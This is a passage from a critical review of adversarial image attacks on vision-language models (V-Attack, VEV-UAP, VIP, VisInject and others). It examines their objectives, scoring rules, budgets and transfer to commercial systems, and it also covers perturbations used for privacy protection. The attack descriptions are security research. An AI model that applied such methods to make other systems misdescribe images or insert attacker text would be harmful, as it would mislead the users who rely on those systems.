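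J leaves out all the other patches, so no term penalizes a change to the lawn. The perturbation covers the whole image and, in the main experiments, can change every colour value by up to 16/255. By the last block, each patch has drawn on information from the whole image, so gradient updates also change pixels far from the dog. The attack is meant to replace just the dog, but only the VLM's answers can show whether the rest of the description stays the same.

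### What a score of 0.5 can mean

For their main test, Nie and colleagues took 300 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and used GPT-4o to exclude pictures without a clear main object. They added 1,000 images from ImageNet. GPT-4o picked the most prominent object in each picture and proposed a substitute from the same broad category, such as a lion for a bear, a hot-air balloon for an aircraft or a burger for a pizza. The results therefore concern conspicuous objects and fairly close substitutes. Replacing a small background object with something unrelated may well be harder.

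Each VLM described every image in one sentence. For the COCO images, it also answered three questions that GPT-4o had written without naming the object. One asked about the object's position, another about what it was doing or was for, and the third about its type. For the bear, one question was "What is the large creature that occupies most of the frame?"

GPT-4o then scored the answers. An answer gets 1 if it contains the target word, or a closely related term, and not the source word. It gets 0 if it contains the source word and not the target, and 0.5 if it mentions both objects or neither. Nie and colleagues call the average score the attack success rate, which can mislead readers because an answer that mentions neither object still counts as half a success.

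Let a be the share of answers that score 1 and b the share that score 0. The average is then

a + ½ (1 − a − b) = ½ + ½ (a − b).

An average of 0.56 means only that a exceeds b by 12 percentage points. The VLM could have replaced the object in anywhere from 12 per cent of answers, if none scored 0, to 56 per cent, if none scored 0.5. In the first case, the other 88 per cent of answers named both objects or neither. An attack that made every answer too vague to name any object would average 0.5 without replacing anything, which is higher than M-Attack's averages of 0.450 for captions and 0.411 for questions.

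Two scored examples in the supplement illustrate the problem. For a picture of elephants, with "rhinoceros" as the target, all three of the VLM's answers were about a dinosaur. Each answer got 0.5, so the image scored 0.5. For a picture of bananas, with "apples" as the target, the VLM named an apple in one answer, a leaf in another and several bananas in the third. That image also scored 0.5.

The rule doesn't take the rest of the description into account either. The caption for the elephant picture described two toys, a long-snouted dinosaur and a horned rhinoceros. It got the full score of 1 because it named a rhinoceros and no elephant. Nie and colleagues show captions that keep the surroundings, such as a bus on a road with trees and houses along it. But those are chosen examples, and neither the caption score nor the question score measures how often this happens. This gap in the evidence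 matters because the method's claimed advantage is control.

The scores depended little on which language model assigned them. GPT-4o was the original scorer, and it might have favoured itself or the attack because it also chose the objects, wrote the questions and was one of the victims. Nie and colleagues had three other language models score the same answers, and the averages for each victim differed by at most 0.033. The four scorers gave GPT-4o's own captions between 0.645 and 0.678. Language models therefore apply the rule consistently, but this doesn't make the rule a better measure of replacement.

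Correct answers could also get undeserved half points, for instance when a VLM says "plane" and the source word is "aircraft". This can't happen often, because the weakest method in the comparison, an older attack that matches the image's embedding to a caption, averaged only 0.040 for captions and 0.031 for questions. Unattacked images would presumably score about as low.

### Where the 36 per cent comes from

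The next table gives results on the 300 COCO images, with the caption score first and the question score second. The averages are recomputed from the columns.

| Victim model | M-Attack | V-Attack, one surrogate | V-Attack, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.370 / 0.363 | 0.554 / 0.542 | 0.504 / 0.453 |
| InternVL2 | 0.405 / 0.409 | 0.283 / 0.352 | 0.536 / 0.555 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.483 / 0.398 | 0.210 / 0.240 | 0.560 / 0.636 |
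| GPT-4o | 0.544 / 0.475 | 0.445 / 0.391 | 0.668 / 0.597 |
| Average | 0.450 / 0.411 | 0.373 / 0.381 | 0.567 / 0.560 |

In the abstract, Nie and colleagues say that V-Attack improves the success rate "by an average of 36%" over the best earlier methods. That is a relative gain, and it matches the question scores, where the increase from 0.411 to 0.560 is 36 per cent, or 0.149 in absolute terms. For captions, the increase from 0.450 to 0.567 is 26 per cent, or 0.117 in absolute terms.

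DeepSeek-VL contributes a good deal to the larger figure. V-Attack's lead on questions is 0.238 for that model and between 0.090 and 0.146 for the other three. Without DeepSeek-VL, the gain on questions falls to 29 per cent. With only 300 captions per model, sampling error could move each caption score by up to about 0.06 in either direction. The lead of 0.077 on DeepSeek-VL's captions is therefore less certain than the larger leads elsewhere.

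V-Attack outperformed M-Attack on all four victim models and both tasks. With M-Attack, answers scored as keeping the original object outnumbered those scored as replacing it by 18 percentage points, while with V-Attack the replacements led by 12 points. The comparison is reasonable in that both methods used the same three surrogate models, but M-Attack's design suits a different goal, which is to give the whole image the content of another picture. Nie and colleagues tested it on the goal for which they built V-Attack.

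Several averages in the paper don't match their columns. For V-Attack with one surrogate, the main table lists averages of 0.354 and 0.355, but the columns average 0.373 and 0.381. The text gives the caption average with three surrogates as 0.549, while the table correctly has 0.567. Some averages for the weaker methods are also wrong. These errors don't affect the 36 per cent figure, because the two numbers used to calculate it are correct.

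The single-surrogate column mostly reflects how much the attacker knows. On LLaVA, the surrogate is the victim's own encoder, which makes this a grey-box attack, and the scores are higher than with three surrogates that LLaVA doesn't use. On the other three models, a single surrogate does much worse. Nie and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-VL resists the attack because it combines two encoders, SigLIP and SAM, which together differ a lot from those in other VLMs. Its single-surrogate scores of 0.210 and 0.240 fit that explanation. But with three surrogates, none of which has that design, DeepSeek-VL has the highest question score of the four models, so any protection from its unusual encoder is easy to overcome. Under the same cap, the three-surrogate attack also produces perturbations about two and a half times as large on average as those from one surrogate.

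### Commercial models in 2025

Nie and colleagues also tested V-Attack on six newer commercial systems, all released in 2025, using the same 300 COCO images. GPT-5 came out in August and the first version of the paper appeared before the end of the year, so at least the GPT-5 results date from the last months of 2025. The last column of the following table gives the possible range, based on the caption score, for the share of captions that named the new object and not the old one.

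| Victim model | Captions | Questions | Captions with the object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.589 | 0.378 | 18–59% |
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 7–53% |
| Gemini 2.5, thinking version | 0.472 | 0.461 | 0–47% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.453 | 0.440 | 0–45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0–44% |
| Claude 4 | 0.263 | 0.217 | 0–26% |

Nie and colleagues describe V-Attack as highly effective against these models. The scores show that perturbations made on small public encoders change what large commercial systems report, which is worrying. But ten of the twelve scores, including all six for questions, are below 0.5, so in those cases the model kept the original object more often than it named the target. The two exceptions are the captions of GPT-5 and o3.

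Reasoning before answering gave no consistent protection. The thinking version of Gemini 2.5 scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on both tasks. In one example, o3 generated a plan to identify an animal by its biological characteristics, reasoned for 12 seconds and called the dog a cat. This error would be expected if the encoder had already given the language model vectors that resemble a cat's, since further reasoning starts from the same vectors. Claude 4 was clearly the hardest target, but the test doesn't show why.

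The table for these six models has no column for M-Attack or for an attack on patch features, so it cannot show whether value features had any advantage on these systems. It does give some evidence of how well perturbations of this kind transfer.

Results on commercial models also go out of date. The V-Attack scores, for example, were measured on the systems as they ran in 2025. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) introduces a successor to M-Attack and tests it on models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. It warns that providers keep updating the models behind their interfaces and that success rates may shift with later versions.

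### How much the value features contribute

Unlike M-Attack, V-Attack uses values, applies self-attention to them, selects patches, and takes its target from a word. To find out which of these differences matter, Nie and colleagues built two attacks on patch features, using the same surrogates and random crops as V-Attack, and also tested V-Attack with parts removed.

Patch-Attack goes after all the patch features in the image. Nie and colleagues ran it on the 1,000 ImageNet images, using captions only and two budgets:

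| Victim model | Patch-Attack, 8/255 | V-Attack, 8/255 | Patch-Attack, 16/255 | V-Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.289 | 0.352 | 0.388 | 0.471 |
| InternVL2 | 0.261 | 0.315 | 0.325 | 0.425 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.249 | 0.292 | 0.349 | 0.421 |

V-Attack scored highest in every comparison, by 20 per cent on average at the smaller budget and 24 per cent at the larger one. With 1,000 images, the differences at 16/255 are unlikely to be due to chance. However, V-Attack scored lower here than on COCO. With three surrogates, its score on InternVL2's captions was 0.425, compared with 0.536 on COCO.

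This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value features, because Patch-Attack also lacks V-Attack's step for selecting which patches to target. When Nie and colleagues removed that step from V-Attack, DeepSeek-VL's question score fell from 0.636 to 0.463. This 0.173 drop is larger than any gap between Patch-Attack and V-Attack in the table. It is also most of V-Attack's 0.238 lead over M-Attack on the same questions, so a large part of the improvement comes from targeting the right patches.

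The self-attention step helps with questions but hardly at all with captions. Without it, DeepSeek-VL's question score fell from 0.636 to 0.521. Nie and colleagues report that the caption score fell from 0.563 to 0.560, but their main table gives 0.560 for the complete method, which would mean the score didn't change. They suggest that the step matters more for tasks that require detailed visual reasoning, but they don't test this. The step is meant to bring out an object's identity, so it is odd that it makes little or no difference to whether a caption names the object.

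The best evidence for value features is the comparison with X-Attack. X-Attack also selects patches, and according to Nie and colleagues, it differs from V-Attack only in using patch features rather than value features. V-Attack scored higher on every model they tested, in both captioning and question answering. Since both attacks select patches, the selection step alone can't explain the difference.

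Even so, it is unclear what the values are better at. Nie and colleagues describe X-Attack as acting on the patch features that align with the source word. If it finds those patches by comparing the patch features themselves with the word, it will often pick the wrong ones, because the similarity maps for patch features are so disordered. V-Attack would then do better partly because values show more reliably where the dog is, and not only because they are easier to turn into a cat. Giving both attacks the same list of patches would separate these two advantages. It also matters whether X-Attack had its own version of the self-attention step, which made a difference of 0.115 on DeepSeek-VL's questions. Nie and colleagues give the ensemble, the augmentation and the location of the patches as examples of what the two attacks share, but don't mention this step.

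Extending the single-surrogate attack to the values of the last four layers had raised the caption scores, and it also raised the average question score from 0.381 to 0.446. Nie and colleagues see this as confirmation that values are easy to optimize across several layers at once because they are disentangled. Supporting that claim would require the same test with patch features, which might also gain from extra layers. Adding layers improved transfer less than adding surrogates did. On GPT-4o's questions, attacking four layers of one encoder scored 0.413, while attacking the last layer of three encoders scored 0.597.

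All these experiments assume that a value CLIP's text encoder matches to "cat" will make the language model say "cat". But the language model never receives CLIP's text vectors, and it may rely on other features of the image vectors. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property such as colour from a model's vectors. A probe can show that the vectors contain the property, but not that the model uses it.

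They instead ask the VLM a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and compute how changes to the image vectors it receives would affect its internal state just before it answers. This gives a direction for each possible answer. (The V in their equations stands for the visual tokens that enter the language model, not for value features.) By shifting a region's vectors along one of these directions, they could change the colour, clothes or action that the VLM perceived there without changing other attributes. They report that their directions steered the model better than earlier methods did, with 256 times fewer training images. These edits are representation-space perturbations, so they don't show what a pixel attack could achieve. But they do suggest a more direct way to measure whether a region looks like a cat to a particular VLM, for anyone with access to its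 language model. V-Attack has to use CLIP's word vectors because its attacker has access only to the surrogates.

### Later tests by other groups

No other group appears to have published a repeat of the original COCO experiment. The closest thing to an outside test is in *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which compared a new attack with V-Attack and seven other existing methods on aerial and satellite images. The researchers made 500 pairs of images of different land types from two datasets, and tried to make six VLMs describe one image of each pair as if it were the other. An attack succeeded if a language model scored the similarity between the captions of the altered image and the target image above 0.5. All methods had a perturbation budget of 16/255, and V-Attack used five CLIP surrogates.

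Averaged over the six VLMs, V-Attack succeeded less often than M-Attack, on 17 per cent of the images against 33 per cent in one direction and 39 per cent against 44 per cent in the other. V-Attack beat M-Attack on GPT-5-mini in both directions, by 13.2 to 11.8 per cent and by 33.4 to 20.4 per cent, and on GeoChat, a VLM for aerial images, in one direction. Fu and colleagues' new method averaged 72 and 78 per cent.

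These results don't contradict those of Nie and colleagues, because the task is so different. Turning a residential district into a car park changes the whole scene, so there is no single object for the selection step to find, but the halfway threshold will still select some patches. In addition, Nie and colleagues designed V-Attack to aim at a word, whereas the judge in this test compared the caption with the description of a particular image, whose details a word can't convey. In a second experiment, closer to V-Attack's purpose, the VLMs had to choose a scene's category from a list, and the attack succeeded if they chose the target category. Fu and colleagues describe V-Attack as competitive in this experiment and attribute this to its ability to find the value features that belong to a concept, although they didn't test that explanation.

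The ranking of the other methods also changed. SSA-CWA, the attack that Dong and colleagues had used on Bard, scored well below M-Attack on COCO (0.273 against 0.450 for captions), but on the aerial images it beat M-Attack on all six VLMs in both directions. Fu and colleagues attribute this mainly to SSA-CWA's shuffling of image blocks during the search. A method's lead on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence that it will lead on other kinds of image.

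A stricter way of measuring replacement comes from Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. They ask the VLM three questions, each in a new conversation. It has to name the target as the main object, confirm that the target is in the image, and deny that the source is. Only if it does all three do they count a complete replacement. If it confirms the target but fails one of the other two, they count a partial replacement. (A fourth question, for a one-sentence description, doesn't enter the count.)

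Their own attack, TokRA, needs full access to the victim model's encoder and projector. It pushes each vector that the language model receives towards the vector at the same position in a target image. They tested it on Qwen3-VL with 469 pairs of COCO images. At a budget of 4/255, the VLM confirmed the target in 80.6 per cent of cases, but the replacement was complete in only 38.2 per cent. At 2/255, the two figures were 35.0 and 8.7 per cent. Checking only whether the new object appears in the answer would therefore make the attack look much more successful.

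Zhang and colleagues also found that an attack can remove the source object without inserting the target, and vice versa. An output-targeted attack often got the VLM to confirm the target but left the source in place. Its rate of complete replacement stayed at about 24 per cent even when they raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255. They also adapted a version of PA-Attack for targeted use. Over the same range of budgets, the VLM's rate of denying the source rose from 7.5 to 31 per cent, but it named the target in only about 0.5 per cent of cases. Nie and colleagues give half a point to an answer that names neither object, so an attack like this could score reasonably well under their rule without inserting the target.

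The results for TokRA also give a reason to doubt that VLMs cleanly separate objects from their surroundings. In one example, the original image showed a dog lying on sunlit stone steps, and the target image showed a tabby cat. TokRA was meant to replace the whole scene, but the VLM described the cat lying on the steps from the original image. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion, and they found it in both complete and partial replacements. A local attack is meant to produce a caption with the new object in the old surroundings, but here TokRA produced one unintentionally. Examples of intact surroundings are therefore weaker evidence for V-Attack's precision than they seem.

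No one has directly compared TokRA with V-Attack. Zhang and colleagues left V-Attack out of their comparison because it is designed to transfer to models the attacker can't inspect, and they note that nobody had reported its results on Qwen3-VL. TokRA didn't converge on LLaVA-1.5 in the number of steps they allowed. The published V-Attack scores can't replace a direct comparison, because the example questions in that test are all open-ended questions about what the object is, and none asks whether the original object is still there.

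## Disrupting every answer or hiding one region

V-Attack needs a word for the object that should appear in the answer. An attacker who doesn't care what the VLM says, or who only wants something to go unmentioned, doesn't need one. *Doubly-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024) describes a single pattern that disrupts a VLM's answers about almost any photograph. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues hide one region of a photograph from the VLM while trying to preserve its description of the rest. Both attacks target value features but change them in different ways.

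### One pattern for every image

The pattern is a universal perturbation. Kim and colleagues posted it in December 2024 and called it Doubly-UAP because it works across both images and questions. They later revised the paper under a new title, tested newer models and renamed the attack VEV-UAP (VEV stands for "vision encoder vulnerable-component-targeted"). The search is the same as in the first step of the RR score and targets the values in the middle layers. It maximizes the average of 1 − cos(V_l(x), V_l(x + δ)), where V_l(x) stands for the values in layer l for image x. It uses 200 training photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 200,000 in all, without their labels. The perturbation budget is 16/255.

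This objective rewards only a change in a value's direction. A value that shrinks from (10, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) scores 0, while one that turns to either (0, 10, 0) or (0, 0, 10) scores 1. The search can therefore use whatever direction it can reach in all 200,000 images at once.

Kim and colleagues plotted the values as a grid, with a row for each patch and a column for each channel. In altered images, the grid shows vertical stripes because each channel has nearly the same value in every patch. In layer 23 of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the stripes fall in the same places whatever the photograph shows. This helps explain how one adversarial pattern can work for every image. The values reflect that pattern more than the scene, so the language model receives similar vectors for very different photographs.

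The search targeted only layers 14 to 17, and the damage carries forward from them to layer 23. Kim and colleagues also saw distortion in layer 9, which every pixel change has to pass through to reach layer 14.

In all five VLMs examined, the altered image also blurred or shifted the language model's attention, even among the words of the question, which were unchanged. The words come after the image in the sequence and their vectors take in image content, so corrupted image vectors can alter how the words attend to one another. The evidence for the attention changes is a set of example maps, with no measurement over many images. The effect is easier to see in the output, where LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 often repeat a meaningless phrase, and Qwen2.5-VL, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 give misleading answers.

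### What counts as a changed answer

Kim and colleagues asked the VLMs to name the main object in each of 5,000 other ImageNet photographs, in a word or short phrase. CLIP's text encoder turned the answers for the clean and altered images into vectors, and an attack counted as successful if the two vectors' cosine similarity was below 0.9. A large enough change in the answer would therefore count even if it corrected a wrong answer.

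A VLM can also give two different answers about the same clean photograph, for instance when it picks its words partly at random. The first column of numbers shows how often its answers differed under the same rule.

| Victim model | Clean images | Strongest embedding-based attack | VEV-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4% | 29.9% | 96.1% |
| LLaVA | 22.1% | 67.9% | 97.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 3.5% | 62.9% | 94.1% |
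| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.4% | 78.8% | 96.4% |

On MiniGPT-4, 42.5 per cent of answers counted as changed without any attack, so an attack's success rate on that model is hard to interpret without subtracting this baseline.

VEV-UAP scores about the same on all four models in the table, but its lead over the embedding-based attacks ranges from 66 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 to 18 on Qwen2.5-VL. Kim and colleagues built those embedding-based attacks themselves by extending three single-image methods to a universal pattern. The one that reached 29.9 per cent on LLaVA-1.5 even uses the correct labels, pushing the image embedding away from the caption "A photo of" followed by the correct class. The table is good evidence that values are a better target than final embeddings for a universal attack on LLaVA-1.5, but weaker evidence about how well a universal attack on embeddings could do if it were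 designed as one from the start.

The result on LLaVA-1.5 doesn't depend on the exact threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, VEV-UAP still succeeded on 92.5 per cent of images, compared with 20.7 per cent for the best rival. Kim and colleagues also checked whether the correct label was the closest match to the answer among all of ImageNet's labels. It was for 22.0 per cent of clean images and 1.0 per cent of altered ones. The figure for clean images is low, probably because ImageNet has many narrow categories.

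In the revised paper, GPT-4o also compares the two answers and rates their factual deviation on a scale of 1 to 10. It is instructed to treat an irrelevant reply as a severe deviation, so a nonsense phrase and a fluent false description can both get a high rating, although the false description is much harder for a user to notice.

Questions with fixed answers separate these two kinds of failure better. On VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 80.0 to 0.3 per cent, while the strongest embedding-based attack reduced it only to 69.6 per cent. Many VQAv2 questions are yes-or-no, so a model that couldn't see the picture but still tried to answer would get a fair number right. A score of 0.3 per cent means LLaVA-1.5 has more or less stopped answering, which fits the repeated phrases.

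Under VEV-UAP, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the same questions was 42.8 per cent, only slightly lower than the 45.7 per cent under an embedding-based attack. Yet VEV-UAP had changed 96.4 per cent of the model's answers about the main object. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 46.8 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent under the best rival attack. Some of the remaining correct answers are presumably guesses, and others may rest on details that the perturbation left intact. The scores don't distinguish between the two, but they show that only the LLaVA models collapsed almost completely.

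Making the pattern for LLaVA-1.5 took 3.19 hours, compared with 20.42 hours for universal versions of attacks that run the gradient through the whole VLM. Most of this 6.4-fold saving comes from leaving out the language model, although Kim and colleagues attribute it to their choice of a few layers in the encoder. Embedding-based attacks, which also stay inside the encoder, took between 3.55 and 3.67 hours, almost 17 hours less than the whole-VLM attacks. Stopping at the middle layers saves about 20 minutes more. Once the pattern is made, attacking another image only requires adding the pattern to it, and the same pattern works on LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 when they share an encoder.

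### Changing an answer without choosing it

VEV-UAP has no target, so its user can't choose what the VLM will say. A targeted attack may also only disrupt the answer. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured separately whether their attack disrupted the answer and whether it produced the target text. The attack optimizes for the model's output text rather than its value features. It first optimizes an image so that several open VLMs output a chosen phrase, such as an invitation to visit a website. A pretrained network then converts this image into a perturbation of at most 16/255, which they add to ordinary photographs and screenshots.

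A comparison of 6,615 pairs of answers from four VLMs found changes in 66.4 per cent, by a simple measure of text overlap. A language model judged 46.6 per cent to have changed substantially. Only 50 answers, or 0.756 per cent, contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. Most of the clearest cases involved screenshots or scanned documents. In one, the VLM described a code editor as a web browser and included the attacker's web address.

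The size of this gap depends partly on the method. Liu and Lao believe the second step tends to lose the exact wording, and a phrase is a harder target than an object. V-Attack, for example, uses one-word targets and gets much better results. Still, the VisInject figures are a good reason not to treat a high rate of changed answers as control over what the answers say.

BLIP-2 makes up a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, although Liu and Lao had included it among the models they optimized the image on. They call it fully immune and suggest that one cause may be the narrow connector between its encoder and its language model, which compresses the image into 32 vectors. But in *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) changed over 90 per cent of the same model's answers to selected questions, using the same budget. So BLIP-2's resistance was specific to Liu and Lao's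 attack, and the connector alone doesn't make it robust.

### Hiding a region

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues designed their attack, VIP, for people who share photographs. The owner marks a region, and a VLM should then describe the picture without mentioning what is in that region. People can still see the region, whereas blurring or covering it would also hide it from the intended viewers.

The search makes the following sum as small as possible:

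Σ over blocks and heads [ Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ + λ Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖ ]

Here i runs over all positions and j only over the patches in the marked region. Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to patch j, and ‖vⱼ‖ is the length of that patch's value. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. (The printed formula adds up the sizes of a value's components, while the pseudocode uses its length. Both fall as the value shrinks.)

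In the two-patch example, the dog patch had a weight of 0.8 and the attention output was (8, 2, 0). If the attack lowers that weight to 0.1, the grass patch's weight rises to 0.9 and the output becomes (1, 9, 0). If the attack instead shrinks the dog patch's value to (1, 0, 0), the output becomes (0.8, 2, 0), so the dog component shrinks but the grass component doesn't grow. With both changes, the output is (0.1, 9, 0).

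VEV-UAP's objective depends on the direction of the values, so shrinking a value without turning it would not help. The attack replaces the content of the values with something unrelated to the image. VIP's objective depends on their length, and the attack reduces the amount of content that a region passes on. Turning a value from the direction for "dog" to the one for "cat" would leave VIP's objective unchanged if the length stayed the same.

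Brachemi Meftah and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a box marked around an object that each VLM had recognized before the attack. They then asked the VLM "Is there any [label] in the image?" with the object's name filled in. The table gives the share of images in which the VLM still detected the object, so a lower number means the attack hid the object more often.

| Victim model | Blocks attacked | Attention only | Values only | Both |
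|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1 | 7.0% | 58.3% | 1.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 1–24 | 28.6% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 1–24 | 14.1% | 10.7% | 6.1% |

Combining the two terms works best in every case, but their contributions vary by model. On InstructBLIP, adding the attention term to the value term makes no real difference. On LLaVA-1.5, the attention term produces nearly all of the effect, and the value term fails by itself.

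The number of blocks probably explains much of this, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suspect. On LLaVA-1.5 they attack only the first block, where a patch's value depends on its own pixels alone because no information has yet moved between patches. The search can therefore shrink that value only by altering the region itself. It blurred the region, which made the image visibly worse, and LLaVA-1.5 often named something related to the hidden object, such as a bird when the object was a hen. Attention weights also depend on the queries of all the other patches, so the attention term can use pixels outside the region. Running the value term alone at several depths on one model would separate the effect of depth from that of the model.

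### Why adding deep layers makes the attack fail

VIP always starts from the first block, and the attacker chooses how many of the following blocks to include. The next table shows the results as the number of blocks increased. The figure in brackets is the structural similarity between the clean and altered images, which is 1 for identical images.

| Blocks attacked | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
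| 1 | 26.0% (0.488) | 6.0% (0.541) |
| 1–8 | 11.0% (0.736) | 17.9% (0.689) |
| 1–16 | 6.5% (0.851) | 11.5% (0.808) |
| 1–24 | 6.1% (0.893) | 10.5% (0.864) |
| 1–32 | 65.4% (0.984) | 79.1% (0.984) |

Including more blocks, up to 24, generally made the perturbation less visible. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues think a larger set of blocks gives the search more ways to reach its goal. With 32 blocks, however, the VLMs could again detect most of the objects.

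The paper attributes the failure to wider attention beyond block 24, which breaks the link between a vector and its patch, so that suppressing the vectors at the dog's position no longer hides the dog. That is plausible, but there may be a simpler problem. The similarity of 0.984 means that the search hardly changed the images. This setting was also the fastest, averaging 38 seconds per image on BLIP-2 compared with 67 seconds for 24 blocks, and the search stops early when it no longer makes progress. The search may therefore have got stuck, rather than suppressing the deep vectors without hiding the object. Reporting how far the loss fell would show which happened. The two explanations are compatible, since deep blocks could well give the search misleading gradients.

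### Results without a pixel budget

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran these experiments without a limit on the perturbation, so the detection rates aren't comparable with results at 16/255. In a separate test with a limit of 20/255, which is still looser than 16/255, BLIP-2 detected the hidden object in 30.8 per cent of images and InstructBLIP in 39.6 per cent. Without a limit, the rates were 6.1 and 10.5 per cent. The attack's best result, a detection rate of 1.7 per cent on LLaVA-1.5, was also without a limit, and there is no result with a limit for that model.

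Limiting the perturbation also changes how VIP compares with PRM (patch representation misalignment), an earlier attack that pushes patch features away from their clean state. For this comparison, PRM was adapted to affect only the marked region. Under PRM's usual limit, detection was 19.6 per cent on BLIP-2 and 34.1 per cent on InstructBLIP, lower than VIP's rates at 20/255, and PRM altered the images less. However, VIP kept the captions closer to the originals. On BLIP-2, the similarity between captions of clean and altered images was 0.272 to 0.369 for VIP at 20/255, depending on the text encoder, and 0.114 to 0.262 for PRM. For small perturbations, the evidence supports the claim that VIP does less damage elsewhere, but not that it hides objects better.

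Even this advantage is hard to interpret, because the marked boxes fill 62 to 63 per cent of the image on average, and an accurate caption has to be quite different once the main object is hidden. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues acknowledge that a very high similarity would be a sign of failure. The values-only attack on LLaVA-1.5 is an example, since it had the highest caption similarity of all and hid the object least often. Questions about things outside the box would test more directly whether an attack preserves the rest of the image.

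The search also checks regularly whether the VLM still detects the object and stops once it doesn't. If this check uses the same yes-or-no question as the final test, the detection rate measures how often the search can hide the object from a question already used during the search. The VLM might still detect the object when asked in other ways.

### What the VLM puts in the gap

When an attack hides an object from a VLM, the model may report another object that isn't there. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, give the example of a park scene from which VIP removed a person. InstructBLIP then mentioned a nonexistent fire hydrant and described the picture as an abstract painting. They attribute these errors to the suppression itself, which leaves weak or unusual vectors where the encoder would normally supply content. They argue that the language model fills this gap with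 made-up content.

Their alternative, background-consistent re-encoding (BCR), tries to make the region look like its surroundings to the encoder. It gives the region's patch features the same mean and spread as the background's, and pulls each one towards a weighted mixture of background features. Another loss term keeps the background features unchanged. In the park scene, InstructBLIP left out the person but still mentioned the pigeons and the bench.

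Guesmi and Shafique compared the methods at a budget of 0.2 (51/255), more than three times the usual 16/255. On InstructBLIP with ImageNet photographs, VIP removed the target object from the caption in 93 per cent of cases and BCR in 92 per cent. The share of other objects that stayed in the caption was 0.57 with VIP and 0.81 with BCR, and the rate of invented objects was 0.43 with VIP and 0.19 with BCR.

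Those last two measures may not be separate evidence. They add up to 1 in 23 of the 24 results that Guesmi and Shafique give for attacked images. Their definitions don't require this, because the first is a share of the objects in the clean caption and the second is a share of those in the new caption. It is safer to treat them as one finding, that BCR keeps more of the original description.

The comparison also doesn't show that a gap causes the inventions, because BCR has a term that protects the background and VIP doesn't, which could explain much of the improvement. BCR doesn't always leave the object out, either. In an underwater scene, it led InstructBLIP to report a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. A sea urchin is plausible on a coral reef, so a reader would be less likely to question this false answer than a fire hydrant in the wrong place.

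BCR's results also suggest that an object doesn't have to be hidden early in the encoder. On InstructBLIP, BCR removed the object from 22 per cent of captions when it targeted early layers, 41 per cent at middle layers and 91 per cent at late ones. On LLaVA-1.5, it targets layers 21 to 24, close to where the projector takes its input, while keeping the background vectors near their clean state. If those vectors had picked up enough information about the object to identify it, LLaVA-1.5 should still have named it, but it did so in only about 2 per cent of captions. VIP's difficulty with deep layers may therefore come from its own loss and search rather than from a general limit on where objects can be hidden.

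A caption is an easier test than VIP's direct question, though, because a VLM can leave out something it would confirm if asked. Guesmi and Shafique acknowledge that repeated questions about the region may still reveal what it contains.

### Perturbations as privacy protection

Other protective methods control the answer without altering the content. In *Leave My Images Alone*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) aim to make a VLM refuse every question about a photograph. Their output-targeted attack, ImageProtector, raises the probability of a refusal over a set of likely questions, with a budget of 8/255. On average, across four sets of images, six open VLMs refused 86 per cent of questions when the owner had prepared only for general ones and 95 per cent when the owner knew the exact question.

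With this protection, the VLMs also refused most general-knowledge questions that had nothing to do with the photograph. Protecting an image against a range of questions takes about 46 minutes of computing on LLaVA-1.5. VIP, which only has to run the gradient through the encoder, took about four minutes for the same model, although the two groups may have used different hardware.

Bai and colleagues designed ProAda to make refusals more selective. It trains each perturbation on two sets of questions. The aim is for BLIP-2 to answer "unknown" to questions about private details, such as a person's age, and to answer ordinary questions, such as whether there is a building, as it did before. On 200 photographs, with perturbations limited to 16/255, BLIP-2 answered "unknown" to 93.0 per cent of the private questions and kept its answers to 92.4 per cent of the ordinary ones. Most of the test questions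 were not used to train the perturbations. CroPA, an earlier attack, blocked private questions almost as often but preserved only 55.3 per cent of the ordinary answers.

VIP can't make this distinction because it hides a region of the image, not a topic. A photograph may reveal someone's age through their face, clothes and surroundings, and no single box covers all of these. But a refusal doesn't show that the information is gone, since the vectors may still contain it and another language model might be able to use them.

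*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) addresses another drawback, the lasting damage to the photograph. Its method, *CloakDiff*, hides the original image inside the altered one so that a legitimate user can recover the original without loss.

Someone protecting a photograph with any of these methods has to fool whichever model a stranger uses, while an ordinary attacker needs to fool only one. The stranger can also process the image first. Shao and colleagues found that mild random noise nearly eliminated the refusals but lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary images from 92 to about 80 per cent. They count this loss as one reason noise is an insufficient countermeasure, but 80 per cent would probably be good enough for someone searching thousands of photographs for personal details.

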